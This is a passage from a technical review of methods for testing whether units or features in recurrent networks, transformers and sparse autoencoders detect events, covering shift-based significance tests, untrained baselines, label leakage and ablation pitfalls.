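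Recording for longer doesn't prevent false detections caused by slow drifts in firing rate. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random. A standard analysis classified 42 per cent of them as representing the value of an action, when about 10 per cent were expected by chance. Doubling the length of the simulated experiment didn't lower the share. A longer recording reduces the effect of random noise, but slow drifts still correlate with action values by chance.

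A better test compares the real match with matches that must be accidental. A researcher shifts the unit's whole trace in time by some number of steps, recalculates the score, and repeats this for many shifts. If the unit responds to the event, the unshifted score should be higher than nearly all the shifted scores. Shifting breaks the link between the unit and the event but keeps the slow drift, which randomly shuffling the steps would destroy. Meijer still got 41.5 per cent after shuffling.

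In a circular shift, whatever slides off the end of the series returns at the start. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* uses every possible circular shift and points out that each one keeps the series' internal structure. But if a series has a trend, joining its end to its start creates a jump that the original doesn't have. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, found that circular shifts gave false positives in up to 100 per cent of his simulations.

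Harris recommends a linear shift instead. The researcher scores only the middle part of the labels and slides the unit's trace by up to N steps in each direction, so nothing has to wrap around. Let m be the number of positions, including the unshifted one, that score at least as well as the unshifted one. The match is significant at level α if

m ≤ α (N + 1)

With N = 19 and α = 0.05, the unshifted score has to beat all 38 others. In Harris's simulations, this test wrongly accepted fewer than 3 per cent of unrelated pairs, and it found 89 to 100 per cent of the real relationships. Meijer's neurons fell to 4.2 per cent. To reach p = 0.001, N has to be at least 999. (A unit that responds three steps late will score best at a shift of three, so the researcher should correct for the delay before running the test.)

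The linear shift requires at least one of the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over the recording. If that is doubtful, the researcher can pair the unit's trace from one log with the labels from another. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did this with real neurons from the basal ganglia, and the share that seemed to represent action values fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent. But the stricter test detected only 29 per cent of simulated neurons that did represent action values, compared with 42 per cent for the standard analysis.

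Swapping labels between series works well for neural networks because a trained network has the same units every time it runs, and a dataset may hold thousands of series. Harris notes that neuroscientists often can't record the same neurons in several sessions. Swapping only helps if the events fall at different times in different series. In the metal-plate simulations, every load changed direction at the same steps, so swapping the labels would have changed nothing.

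Even better, a researcher who can edit the input can insert events at random times, then compare the real event times with many other sets drawn by the same random rule. Harris calls this the pseudosession method, and it needs no assumption about drift. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses it for the side on which a stimulus appeared. For a network, the researcher could insert a login into a quiet stretch of a log, although the network may respond abnormally to a login without the usual messages around it.

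Shifts can also correct for the size of the search. For each shift, the researcher scores all 2,000 pairs of units and events and keeps the highest score. If the best real score is higher than 95 per cent of these, it is unlikely to be due to luck. Because each shift moves all the units together, this also allows for units with similar activity.

### What an untrained network can already do

A real match between a unit and an event may not show that the network learned anything. Suppose a network that reads a log has a separate input for logins, and its starting weights come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among 100 units, the largest weight on the login input will be about 2.5 on average. Every login then adds about 2.5 to that unit's total input, even before training.

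The researcher should repeat the whole search in untrained networks of the same design, recording the best score each time, and should also score the raw inputs in the same way. If the rate of turning identifies sharp turns as well as Dong and colleagues' unit does, the unit may only be passing on its input. It could still affect the network's answer, but it would be weak evidence of learning.

Researchers have recently run such checks on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite another network's activations as a few active features chosen from a large learned dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which words activated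 the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network.

The features themselves differed. Those in the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. The random networks probably preserve patterns already in the text. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random networks in small models, so the score is useful in some cases. It measures whether someone can describe a feature, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

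In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the language model is trained and part of the autoencoder is random. Korznikov and colleagues fixed some of its weights at their random starting values, or let them move only slightly. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. In a test that changed features to edit the model's answers, they scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. So even a successful intervention doesn't guarantee that a feature is one the model uses as such. (The weights that could move had room to learn something, since they only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting values.)

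Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried reproduced 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common. Autoencoders like these may therefore miss rare events.

### Market regimes that disappeared

The clearest warning about time series comes from Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), who retracted their own findings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, they studied a six-layer Mamba network, a state-space model in which the current input sets how much of the old state to keep. They trained it to predict a share's return over the next five days, using about 21 years of data for 50 large American companies. They then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations to see whether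 the features distinguished rising (bull), falling (bear) and sideways markets.

In an earlier version of the study, a classifier using the features identified these market regimes with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. This was easy for two reasons. The regime labels came from a statistical model that used market returns, volatility, the gap between long and short interest rates, and returns above the risk-free rate. Several of the network's 33 inputs were the same quantities or close substitutes, a problem called label leakage. Roy and colleagues had also trained an extra output of the network to identify the regime.

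They removed three of the overlapping inputs and the extra output, and corrected the list of companies so that it didn't favour those that later did well. They also tested a second regime label, built from indicators that weren't among the inputs. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three regimes:

| What the classifier reads | Original label | Independent label |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |
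| Hidden state of the trained network | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| Features of the trained network | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Features of an untrained network | 0.364 | 0.314 |

On the original label, the features do worse than the raw inputs and only slightly better than the features of a network that has learned nothing. Their accuracy is 77.6 per cent, but accuracy can be high even when results on the less common regimes are poor. On the independent label, random guessing scores 0.315, so nothing in the table does much better than chance.

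To find the cause of the perfect score, Roy and colleagues trained networks with each combination of the two suspects:

| | Overlapping inputs included | Overlapping inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra regime output trained | 1.00 | about 0.4 |
| No extra regime output | about 0.4 | 0.398 |

The grid shows that the effect required both the overlapping inputs and the extra output. The overlapping inputs made the regime easy to calculate, but apparently only the extra output rewarded the network for keeping the result. If the researchers had removed just one of the two, the score would have collapsed and they might have concluded that this one alone was responsible.

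The original result had passed several ordinary checks. The score fell when the researchers scrambled the labels, and it stayed near 1.00 in periods left out of training, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. These checks cannot detect leakage, because the inputs contain the answer in every period.

Roy and colleagues had also reported a detector of regime changes, which flagged days when the pattern of features changed sharply. The data contain 97 regime changes in 4,647 days, so a day chosen at random has a 2.1 per cent chance of being one. With the controls in place and the threshold set at the top 2 per cent of days, the detector's precision was 2.2 per cent, or about two hits in 93 alarms. Its average precision over 1,000 circular shifts was 2.1 per cent. A second detector, based on the network's gate, found 31 per cent of the changes, but with a precision of 2.4 per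 cent it must have raised an alarm on more than a quarter of all days. Both detectors failed the circular-shift test, even though that test is lenient and tends to produce false positives.

A few features survived. Feature 229 correlated at 0.79 with an index of financial stress that the network never received, and feature 119 correlated at 0.77 with that index and 0.72 with official recessions. Roy and colleagues think these features probably follow the volatility of share prices, which rises in a crisis and was still among the inputs. The stress index and the recession series also change slowly, and the data cover only two recessions. These correlations therefore need the shift test as much as the detectors of regime changes do, but the researchers report it only for the detectors.

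The network had no skill at predicting returns on new data, so it was unlikely to contain a useful representation of the market. Failing to find one is therefore not evidence about networks that forecast well. The study examined sparse features rather than single units, but a unit that appears to detect a bear market could be an artefact for the same reasons.

### How to report an event detector

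The table shows what a report could contain, using an invented unit in a network that predicts the next message in a server log. The event is a login soon after a failed password. It can't be identified from any single message, so the network has to retain information about the failure.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Size of the search | 100 units, 20 types of event |
| Where the labels come from | a script that never reads the unit; the event is neither an input nor a training target |
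| Results on fresh series, with the threshold and delay already fixed | finds 930 of 1,000 events; 930 of 1,010 responses are correct; F1 0.93 |
| Ordinary activations | events become more common in each of five bands of activation, in logs from two companies |
| Extreme inputs | same result without the longest and busiest 1 per cent of logs |
| Best F1 among all 2,000 pairs after swapping labels between logs | at most 0.11 in 1,000 swaps |
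| Best F1 from the current message alone | 0.46, by treating every login as the event |
| Best F1 of any unit in ten untrained networks | 0.52 |
| Changed context | still finds 91 per cent of events at night and 88 per cent when other messages separate the failure from the login |
| Effect of copying in the unit's value from a log without the event | accuracy on the next message falls from 81 to 44 per cent after the event and stays the same elsewhere |

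## Is an event carried by one unit or by the whole state?

Even a unit that passed every check in that table could be only a small part of how the network handles the event. The hidden state of 100 units is a point in a space with 100 dimensions, and each unit is one axis. An event may move the point along a single axis, so that one unit carries the event. It may also move the point in a fixed direction between the axes, so that many units change a little. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions. Or the movement may depend on where the point already was, and then no fixed unit or direction fully describes the event. Researchers have good examples of all three, but mostly from different kinds of network.

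### Sentiment as a position on a line

The networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained to classify reviews are the standard example of an explanation that uses the whole state. The researchers trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and a fourth design on three sets of reviews. Plots of the units over a review looked inscrutable, so they studied how the whole state moves. Write one step of the network as h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t). They searched for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the input is zero, by minimising

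q(h) = (1/N) |h − F(h, 0)|²

where N is the number of units. They started the search from many states that the network had actually visited, and found about 500 fixed points for each design. The points lay along a curve, close to a straight line. Neutral words left the state about where it was. A word such as "delicious" pushed it towards one end and "mediocre" pushed it towards the other, so the position at the end of the review gave the answer.

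To see why the state stays where a word has pushed it, they replaced the network near each fixed point with a linear approximation:

Δh_t = J_rec Δh_{t−1} + J_inp x_t

Here Δh is the distance from the fixed point, and the two matrices hold the slopes of F with respect to the state and the input. A push along an eigenvector of J_rec shrinks by the same factor λ at every step, like a memory with a constant forget gate. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, a push in the slowest direction took about 1,000 steps to fall to 37 per cent, the next two about 100, and the others less. The average review has about 175 words. Over that distance, 84 per cent of a push in the slowest direction survives, but only 17 per cent of a push in a direction that lasts 100 steps. What the network remembers of the opening words is therefore mostly

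r_1 (ℓ_1 · J_inp x)

The part in brackets is a single number for each word. That number moves the state in the direction r_1, which ran along the line of fixed points.

These networks therefore have one number that changes when an opinionated word arrives and then keeps its value. It works like the slow integrator in the login example, with a forget gate of about 0.999, but it is a weighted sum of units. If r_1 coincided with an axis, the network would have a sentiment unit like the one that Radford and colleagues found. Both results describe a nearly one-dimensional record of sentiment, but they differ in whether that record lines up with a unit. The tasks may explain this difference, since the network with the sentiment unit had to predict the next character and so had to keep track of much more than sentiment.

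Two or three weighted sums of the units accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the LSTM's state, far more than in an untrained network. On average, those sums also predict about 90 per cent of a unit's variation, if more variable units count for more in the average. A typical active unit must therefore be close to a mixture of two or three quantities that all the other units share, so there can't be much in its trace that the other units lack, though the trace may be hard to interpret.

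A network with low-dimensional activity can still contain a unit that detects an event. Suppose that 99 units are each on for half of the steps, and that another is on only during an event that takes up 1 per cent of the steps. The detector's variance is 0.0099, against 0.25 for each of the others, so it contributes 0.04 per cent of the total variance. A researcher who kept only enough components to cover 90 per cent of the variance, or even 99, could easily discard the detector.

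The linear approximation also captures context poorly. Near any one fixed point, the effects of words add up, so "not" and "good" each contribute the same amount whether or not the other is present. An event that depends on the order of the inputs, such as a login soon after a failed password, appears only in how the approximation changes from one state to another.

### Recurring states for a repeated pattern

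Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, looked for recurring states. They trained simple recurrent networks to predict the next letter in sequences containing the pattern ABCD. The pattern either repeated without a break or appeared occasionally among Es, or among random Es, Fs and Gs. The networks went through a similar series of states each time ABCD appeared.

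Their method turns these states into strings of symbols by clustering each unit's values and replacing each value with its cluster number. The state of a three-unit network after an A, for example, might become 2-0-1. A recording is then a series of strings, and the method repeatedly merges strings that often occur next to each other, as some text compression programs do. If the strings for A, B, C and D always follow one another, they become a single dictionary entry, called a chunk.

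A look-up table from strings to letters recovered the input without error on test data. This result is weak by itself because each letter enters the hidden state directly when it arrives, so such a table would probably also work for an untrained network. Recovering the letter from five steps earlier would be harder and more informative.

Wu and colleagues also changed the networks' predictions. After a network had read E and then A, and expected B, they replaced its hidden state with the one that normally follows A, B or C. Given B, C or D as the next input, it predicted C, D or E, respectively. But in these sequences C always follows B, whatever came before, so a network that ignored its memory could have made the same predictions. Even where memory matters, replacing the entire state of a simple recurrent network must produce the predictions that normally follow from the new state, because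 the next state depends only on the previous state and the new input. Replacing one unit, then two, and so on, and noting when the prediction changed would help show whether a single unit carries the event.

In sequences with context, where the correct prediction after a letter depended on what had come earlier, training produced additional recurring states. The network had to distinguish two situations in which the latest input was the same, and a list of its recurring states shows this distinction without any labels.

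For larger networks, Wu and colleagues start from a known concept s, such as a word. They average each unit's value over all the steps V(s) at which the concept occurs, and keep the units that stay close to their average every time:

C(s) = { i : |h_{i,j} − h̄_i| ≤ tol for every j in V(s) }

Nothing in this definition requires the unit to behave differently elsewhere, so a unit that is always zero would be a member for every concept. The method then counts the concept as present whenever these units are within a certain distance of their averages. It sets that distance to the largest deviation seen in the training data, which guarantees a hit rate of 100 per cent there. Only the false alarms and the results on new data carry information. (The set C(s) can also shrink to a single unit, so the method doesn't assume that a concept needs a whole population.)

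### Switches driven by noise

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that switch without separate stable states for on and off, although a latch seems to need both.

A hidden Markov model is always in one of several hidden states. It moves between them at random, and each state has its own probabilities for the symbols the model produces. The simplest model that Torre and colleagues used has two states and a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step, so an average stay lasts 20 steps. One state produces the first of three symbols 99 per cent of the time, and the other produces the third symbol equally often. They trained simple recurrent networks with ReLU units to generate sequences with the same statistics, using only random noise as input.

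The trained networks settled at a single fixed point when the noise was turned off. When it was on, the hidden state moved around a closed loop, always in the same direction. It lingered in slow regions, each associated with a different output, and crossed quickly between them. Noise pushed the state around within a slow region until it entered what Torre and colleagues call a kick zone, and the recurrent weights then carried it to the next slow region. They defined slow regions as those where the most likely output took more than eight steps on average to change, and kick zones as those where it took two to eight. The outputs look like jumps between discrete states, although the hidden state moves continuously.

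Counting the slow regions can also underestimate the number of hidden states. When the target was a chain of three, four or five states, the networks formed no additional slow regions along the loop. They adjusted the output weights instead, so that positions on the same loop gave finer gradations of output.

It is less certain how faithfully the networks imitate random switching. Torre and colleagues compared the networks with the hidden Markov models on four measures. Three are the frequencies of the symbols, the probabilities of one symbol following another, and the share of steps at which the symbol changes. A network that switched in a regular rhythm at the right average rate could do well on all three. The fourth compares whole sequences and should detect a rhythm, but it combines every kind of difference into one distance.

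This study often supports looking at the whole state, but it also contains single units tied to an event. Larger groups of units accumulate the noise and drive a small set of "kick neurons", which start the crossings. Torre and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the units. The kick neurons cause the crossings and can't be detecting them, because nothing in the input marks a crossing. In a recording, a kick neuron could be mistaken for a detector that fires slightly early. The loop explains why the network switches, and the kick neurons are where a small change in activation would make it switch.

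### Sparse features in a forecasting model

In the version of the sparse autoencoder known as TopK, which keeps only the k largest feature values, the equations are

```
z = TopK( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
```

where x is the activation of the original network, z holds the feature values and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Because there are more features than units, the method can in principle separate events that overlap in every unit. Studies of language models give it some support. Chen, Cao and colleagues, in *The Knowledge Microscope*, found that features had a stronger influence than neurons on the facts a model expressed, and that their activations distinguished better between related and unrelated facts.

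For time series, the most detailed evidence comes from a transformer, not a recurrent network. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at six points in Chronos, a transformer that forecasts many kinds of series. The version studied has 710 million weights and sorts each value of a series into one of 4,096 bins. Each autoencoder has 8,192 features, of which 64 can be active at once. Mishra labelled the features by correlating them with artificial series that contained trends, seasons, sudden shifts of level and other patterns. Mishra also removed features one at a time and measured how much the forecasts of real series got worse, using CRPS, an error score that compares a whole probability distribution with the actual outcome.

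| Encoder layer | Features with a label | Features ever active | Features removed, one at a time | Median harm | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | 4.8% | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Middle | 25.8% | 23.3% | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| Last | 59.8% | 54.0% | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| Last, with more data | 59.8% | 54.0% | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

In the middle layer, 1,024 features are labelled "upward level shift", almost half of the labelled features there. Removing features from this layer also did the most harm. Mishra concludes that Chronos forecasts mainly by detecting abrupt changes and relies less on recognising periodic patterns. If that is right, event detection is central to a successful forecasting model, and sparse features are the way to observe it.

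The labels are less reliable than the conclusion suggests. Across all six points, 82.8 per cent of the features have no label. In the encoder layers, the share of features with a label is close to the share that are active, so many of the unlabelled features may never respond. That would also mean almost every active feature received a label, as one would expect if the standard for a match was low. The two shares can't come from exactly the same data, though, because slightly more features have labels than are active.

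The middle layer's labels are also lopsided, with 1,024 features for upward shifts and fewer than ten for downward ones. A layer that detects abrupt changes should need both. Many of the 1,024 may merely respond to high values, since such features would also correlate with a series that jumps up and stays there. Mishra chose which features to remove by the size of their decoder weights and doesn't give the label of number 4616, whose removal was the most harmful. The evidence linking level shifts to harm therefore comes only from comparing three layers.

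The 200 features in the last row raise a different problem. Removing any one of them made the error worse by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. It is hard to believe that 200 features with different roles all matter equally. A likelier explanation is that the measurement includes the autoencoder's own mistakes. To remove a feature, Mishra set it to zero, calculated x̂ from the remaining features, and put x̂ in place of x. The harm was the difference from the original model's error. It is therefore a sum,

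harm of feature j = R + E_j

where R is the damage from using x̂ instead of x with every feature intact, and E_j is the effect of losing feature j. If R is about 2.37, the features in the last row have almost no effect of their own.

Mishra also removed features cumulatively from the last layer, which lets us check this. The error was 3.59 at the start and 3.58 after 200 removals. If each removal had added 2.37, the error would have risen by more than 400. Together, the two results suggest that the original model's error was about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22, and that passing the activations through the autoencoder nearly tripled it before any feature was removed. A large R would not be unusual. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth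 or a hundredth of the compute.

When R is large, Mishra's finding that all 392 removals did harm is not evidence that all the features matter, because removing a feature that was never active would also have scored R, which is above zero.

R can't explain the middle layer's largest harm, which came from removing feature 4616 and is about 30 times the layer's median. The feature clearly affects the forecast, but the size of the effect is odd, because removing it alone raised the error by 38.61, while removing 64 features cumulatively raised the error only to 25.32. Mishra ranked the features for both tests by their decoder weights, so the 64 probably include feature 4616. Removing it with 63 others would then do less harm than removing it alone. The early layer has the same pattern, with a largest single harm of 26.32 and a final error of 21.54. Some of the damage must come from putting the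 model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which can also happen when a researcher sets a single unit to zero.

Both problems have simple remedies. Comparing each removal with the intact reconstruction cancels R. Alternatively, one can keep the autoencoder's errors out of the model by subtracting only the feature's own contribution from the original activation. This gives x − z_j d_j, where d_j is the feature's column of W_dec. To keep the model in a typical state, one could set the feature to its value in another real series without a level shift, instead of to zero.

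Researchers have also reported a sparse feature for cyclones in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. GraphCast forecasts from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. A cyclone is visible in that input, so the feature doesn't show that the model can remember an event. The evidence from recurrent networks is even weaker, because the market features that Roy and colleagues extracted from a Mamba network mostly failed their controls.

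An autoencoder for a recurrent network would need some adjustment to find events, because it learns by reducing the average squared error of its reconstruction. If a latch is on for half of the steps and a brief response for 1 per cent of them, and both move the state equally far, ignoring the latch adds 50 times as much error as ignoring the brief response. Training the autoencoder on the changes h_t − h_{t−1} would reduce this imbalance, because a latch changes only when it switches.

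Changing a network's output with a direction doesn't establish that the network uses that direction as a concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also made two vectors that each steered towards one task and whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt designed these vectors to behave this way, and they may be rare among the directions a model uses by itself. But a single unit is also a direction, so holding a unit at an extreme value could mislead us in the same way.

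### The renewed case for single neurons

The move away from neurons began with observations like one Anthropic cited in 2023, that a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Also in 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay gives a very different estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job.

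The essay attributes most of the apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated. This explanation is plausible, and researchers can check it by saving the network at several points in training. But an imaginative person can connect almost any two inputs after the fact, so a better test is whether the explanation predicts something new.

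*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports such tests on a newer Qwen model. AI agents experimented on a neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This is much stronger evidence than a list of top-activating samples, because a wrong description would rarely lead to such strong activation.

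Predictions of a rare event can have high accuracy but low precision. If a neuron fired in one passage out of 100, and predictions of whether it fired were wrong 5 per cent of the time, both for passages where it fired and for passages where it didn't, their precision would be only 16 per cent, meaning that the neuron fired in only 16 per cent of the passages where it was predicted to.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that responds to questions about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and about the author of a Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, which explains a mixture that looks arbitrary from the inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

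They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Even if individual neurons are readable, an event could therefore be spread over dozens of them. In the second part of their work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is consistent with this possibility.

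Neurons might also describe a computation concisely even when no single neuron is enough by itself. Arora and colleagues found that the neurons of language models are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace which components cause a given output. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations at every token, the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9 per cent.

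That figure comes from one model, in which only a few groups of neurons, called experts, run for each token. The model also has an expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting it, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. Their number still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The list of neurons behind a single prediction is therefore still far too long to read.

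### What carries over to recurrent networks

These studies all use "neuron" to mean a unit in the middle of a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token. The neuron takes a value, adds that value times a fixed vector to the residual stream (the running total that the layers pass along), and plays no further part in processing that token. A recurrent unit also has to hold information for later steps, and this changes which of the arguments apply.

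A unit in a recurrent network can also be read by what it contributes, but only for one step. In a simple recurrent network, unit j adds h_j times the jth column of U to every unit's total at the next step. That column is fixed, like a neuron's output vector. In an LSTM, the unit has four such columns, one for each of the three gates and one for the candidate. Lakretz and colleagues used the weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the two number units to show how the network could protect a stored number. But the contribution then passes through g or a gate, mixes with everything else and returns at the step after. Ten steps later, its effect depends on the other units' activity along the way, so no single vector describes it.

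It makes sense to treat a recurrent unit's positive and negative values separately, because tanh units and LSTM hidden states often use both signs. In seven of the 20 Italian networks, the main number unit used one sign for singular and the other for plural. A search that assigned each unit only one label would classify such a unit as a mixture of two conditions.

The findings on weak activations are less likely to carry over to recurrent networks. A neuron in a language model has most of its influence when its activation is near the top or bottom of its range, which is rare. A latch or counter in a recurrent network may stay at a high value for hundreds of steps, and a value near zero can also be informative, such as when a count has just been reset. Small errors can also build up over time, much as a stored value fades when the forget gate is slightly below 1.

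The most important difference concerns superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer working close to its capacity compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression far more and overlaps everywhere would create too much interference. A recurrent hidden state plays both roles. Its units pass through a function that acts on each one separately, as MLP neurons do, which favours aligning events with single units. But the same units also have to hold everything the network remembers, which favours compressing it into overlapping directions. The argument therefore doesn't settle what to expect from an LSTM.

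Having few units adds to the pressure to share them between events. The Gemma figures imply about 1.3 million neurons in the largest model, while the recurrent networks with named units have mostly had between ten and a few thousand. But these networks often have less to remember. Wang and Gupta could forecast a river nearly as well with two numbers as with more, and a 64-unit LSTM could give each of those numbers its own unit. The ratio of things a network must remember at once to units it has is probably a better guide than either number alone.

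In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post about the neuron studies, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the work to transfer directly to other language models, though perhaps only until fully recurrent designs become the norm. Repeating the audit on a recurrent network would take less work, because an LSTM with 650 units per layer has few enough for researchers to describe every one, test the descriptions on new text, and report how many failed.

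### Observations that would tell the answers apart

An easy first test is to apply a random rotation to the hidden state, which replaces the units with the same number of random mixtures and loses no information. Suppose that one of 100 units follows an event perfectly, and that the others vary equally and independently. After a rotation, the best of the 100 mixtures will have a correlation with the event of only about 0.27. If the event was already spread over many units, a rotation changes the best correlation little. The researcher should first rescale the units and remove their correlations, because otherwise nearly every mixture in a network like the sentiment LSTM would follow the same slow signal.

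Lees and colleagues could apply this test to their LSTM for British rivers, in which cell 48 resembled the snow record. If the best of 64 random mixtures usually follows the snow as well as cell 48 does, the cell isn't special, and the network's representation of snow is better described as a direction in its state.

Researchers have to intervene to distinguish a sparse feature from a more complicated movement of the whole state. Rotating the axes isn't enough, because neither depends on them. Researchers can copy values from a run without the event into a run with it, first for one unit, then for the state's position along one direction, and then for the entire state. If the event moves 100 units equally and later steps read the same direction, copying one unit removes 1 per cent of the effect and copying the position along that direction removes all of it. Copying the entire state always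 removes the whole effect, so it is only a check on the method.

The researcher can also give the state the same small push at many moments. If a feature has a fixed meaning, the push should have about the same effect each time. But in the networks that Torre and colleagues studied, a push that starts a crossing when the state is in the kick zone should fade when the state is in the middle of a slow region.

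Finally, one can train a probe to recognise the event just after it happens, then use it at later times without retraining. The probe will keep working if the information stays in one unit or along one direction, but will fail if the information moves, as it did from unit to unit in the simple networks of Hintze and colleagues.

| Test | One unit carries the event | A fixed direction carries it | It depends on the whole state |
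|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of any single coordinate after a random rotation | much lower | about the same | about the same |
| Copying one unit from a run without the event | removes the effect | removes a small part | removes a small part |
| Copying the position along the best direction | removes the effect | removes the effect | works at some moments only |
| The same push at different moments | similar effects | similar effects | very different effects |
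| Probe trained at the event, used many steps later | works | works | often fails |

In real networks, the same event may be carried by many units at one time and by a single unit at another. In the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, a test in the first few words after a plural subject would have found a distributed code for the subject's number, while a test at the verb would have found a single unit carrying it.

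The answer can also change during training, as it did for the teammate's flag in the capture-the-flag player. Researchers can run the same tests on copies of a network saved at different stages to see whether a unit comes to carry an event gradually or all at once.
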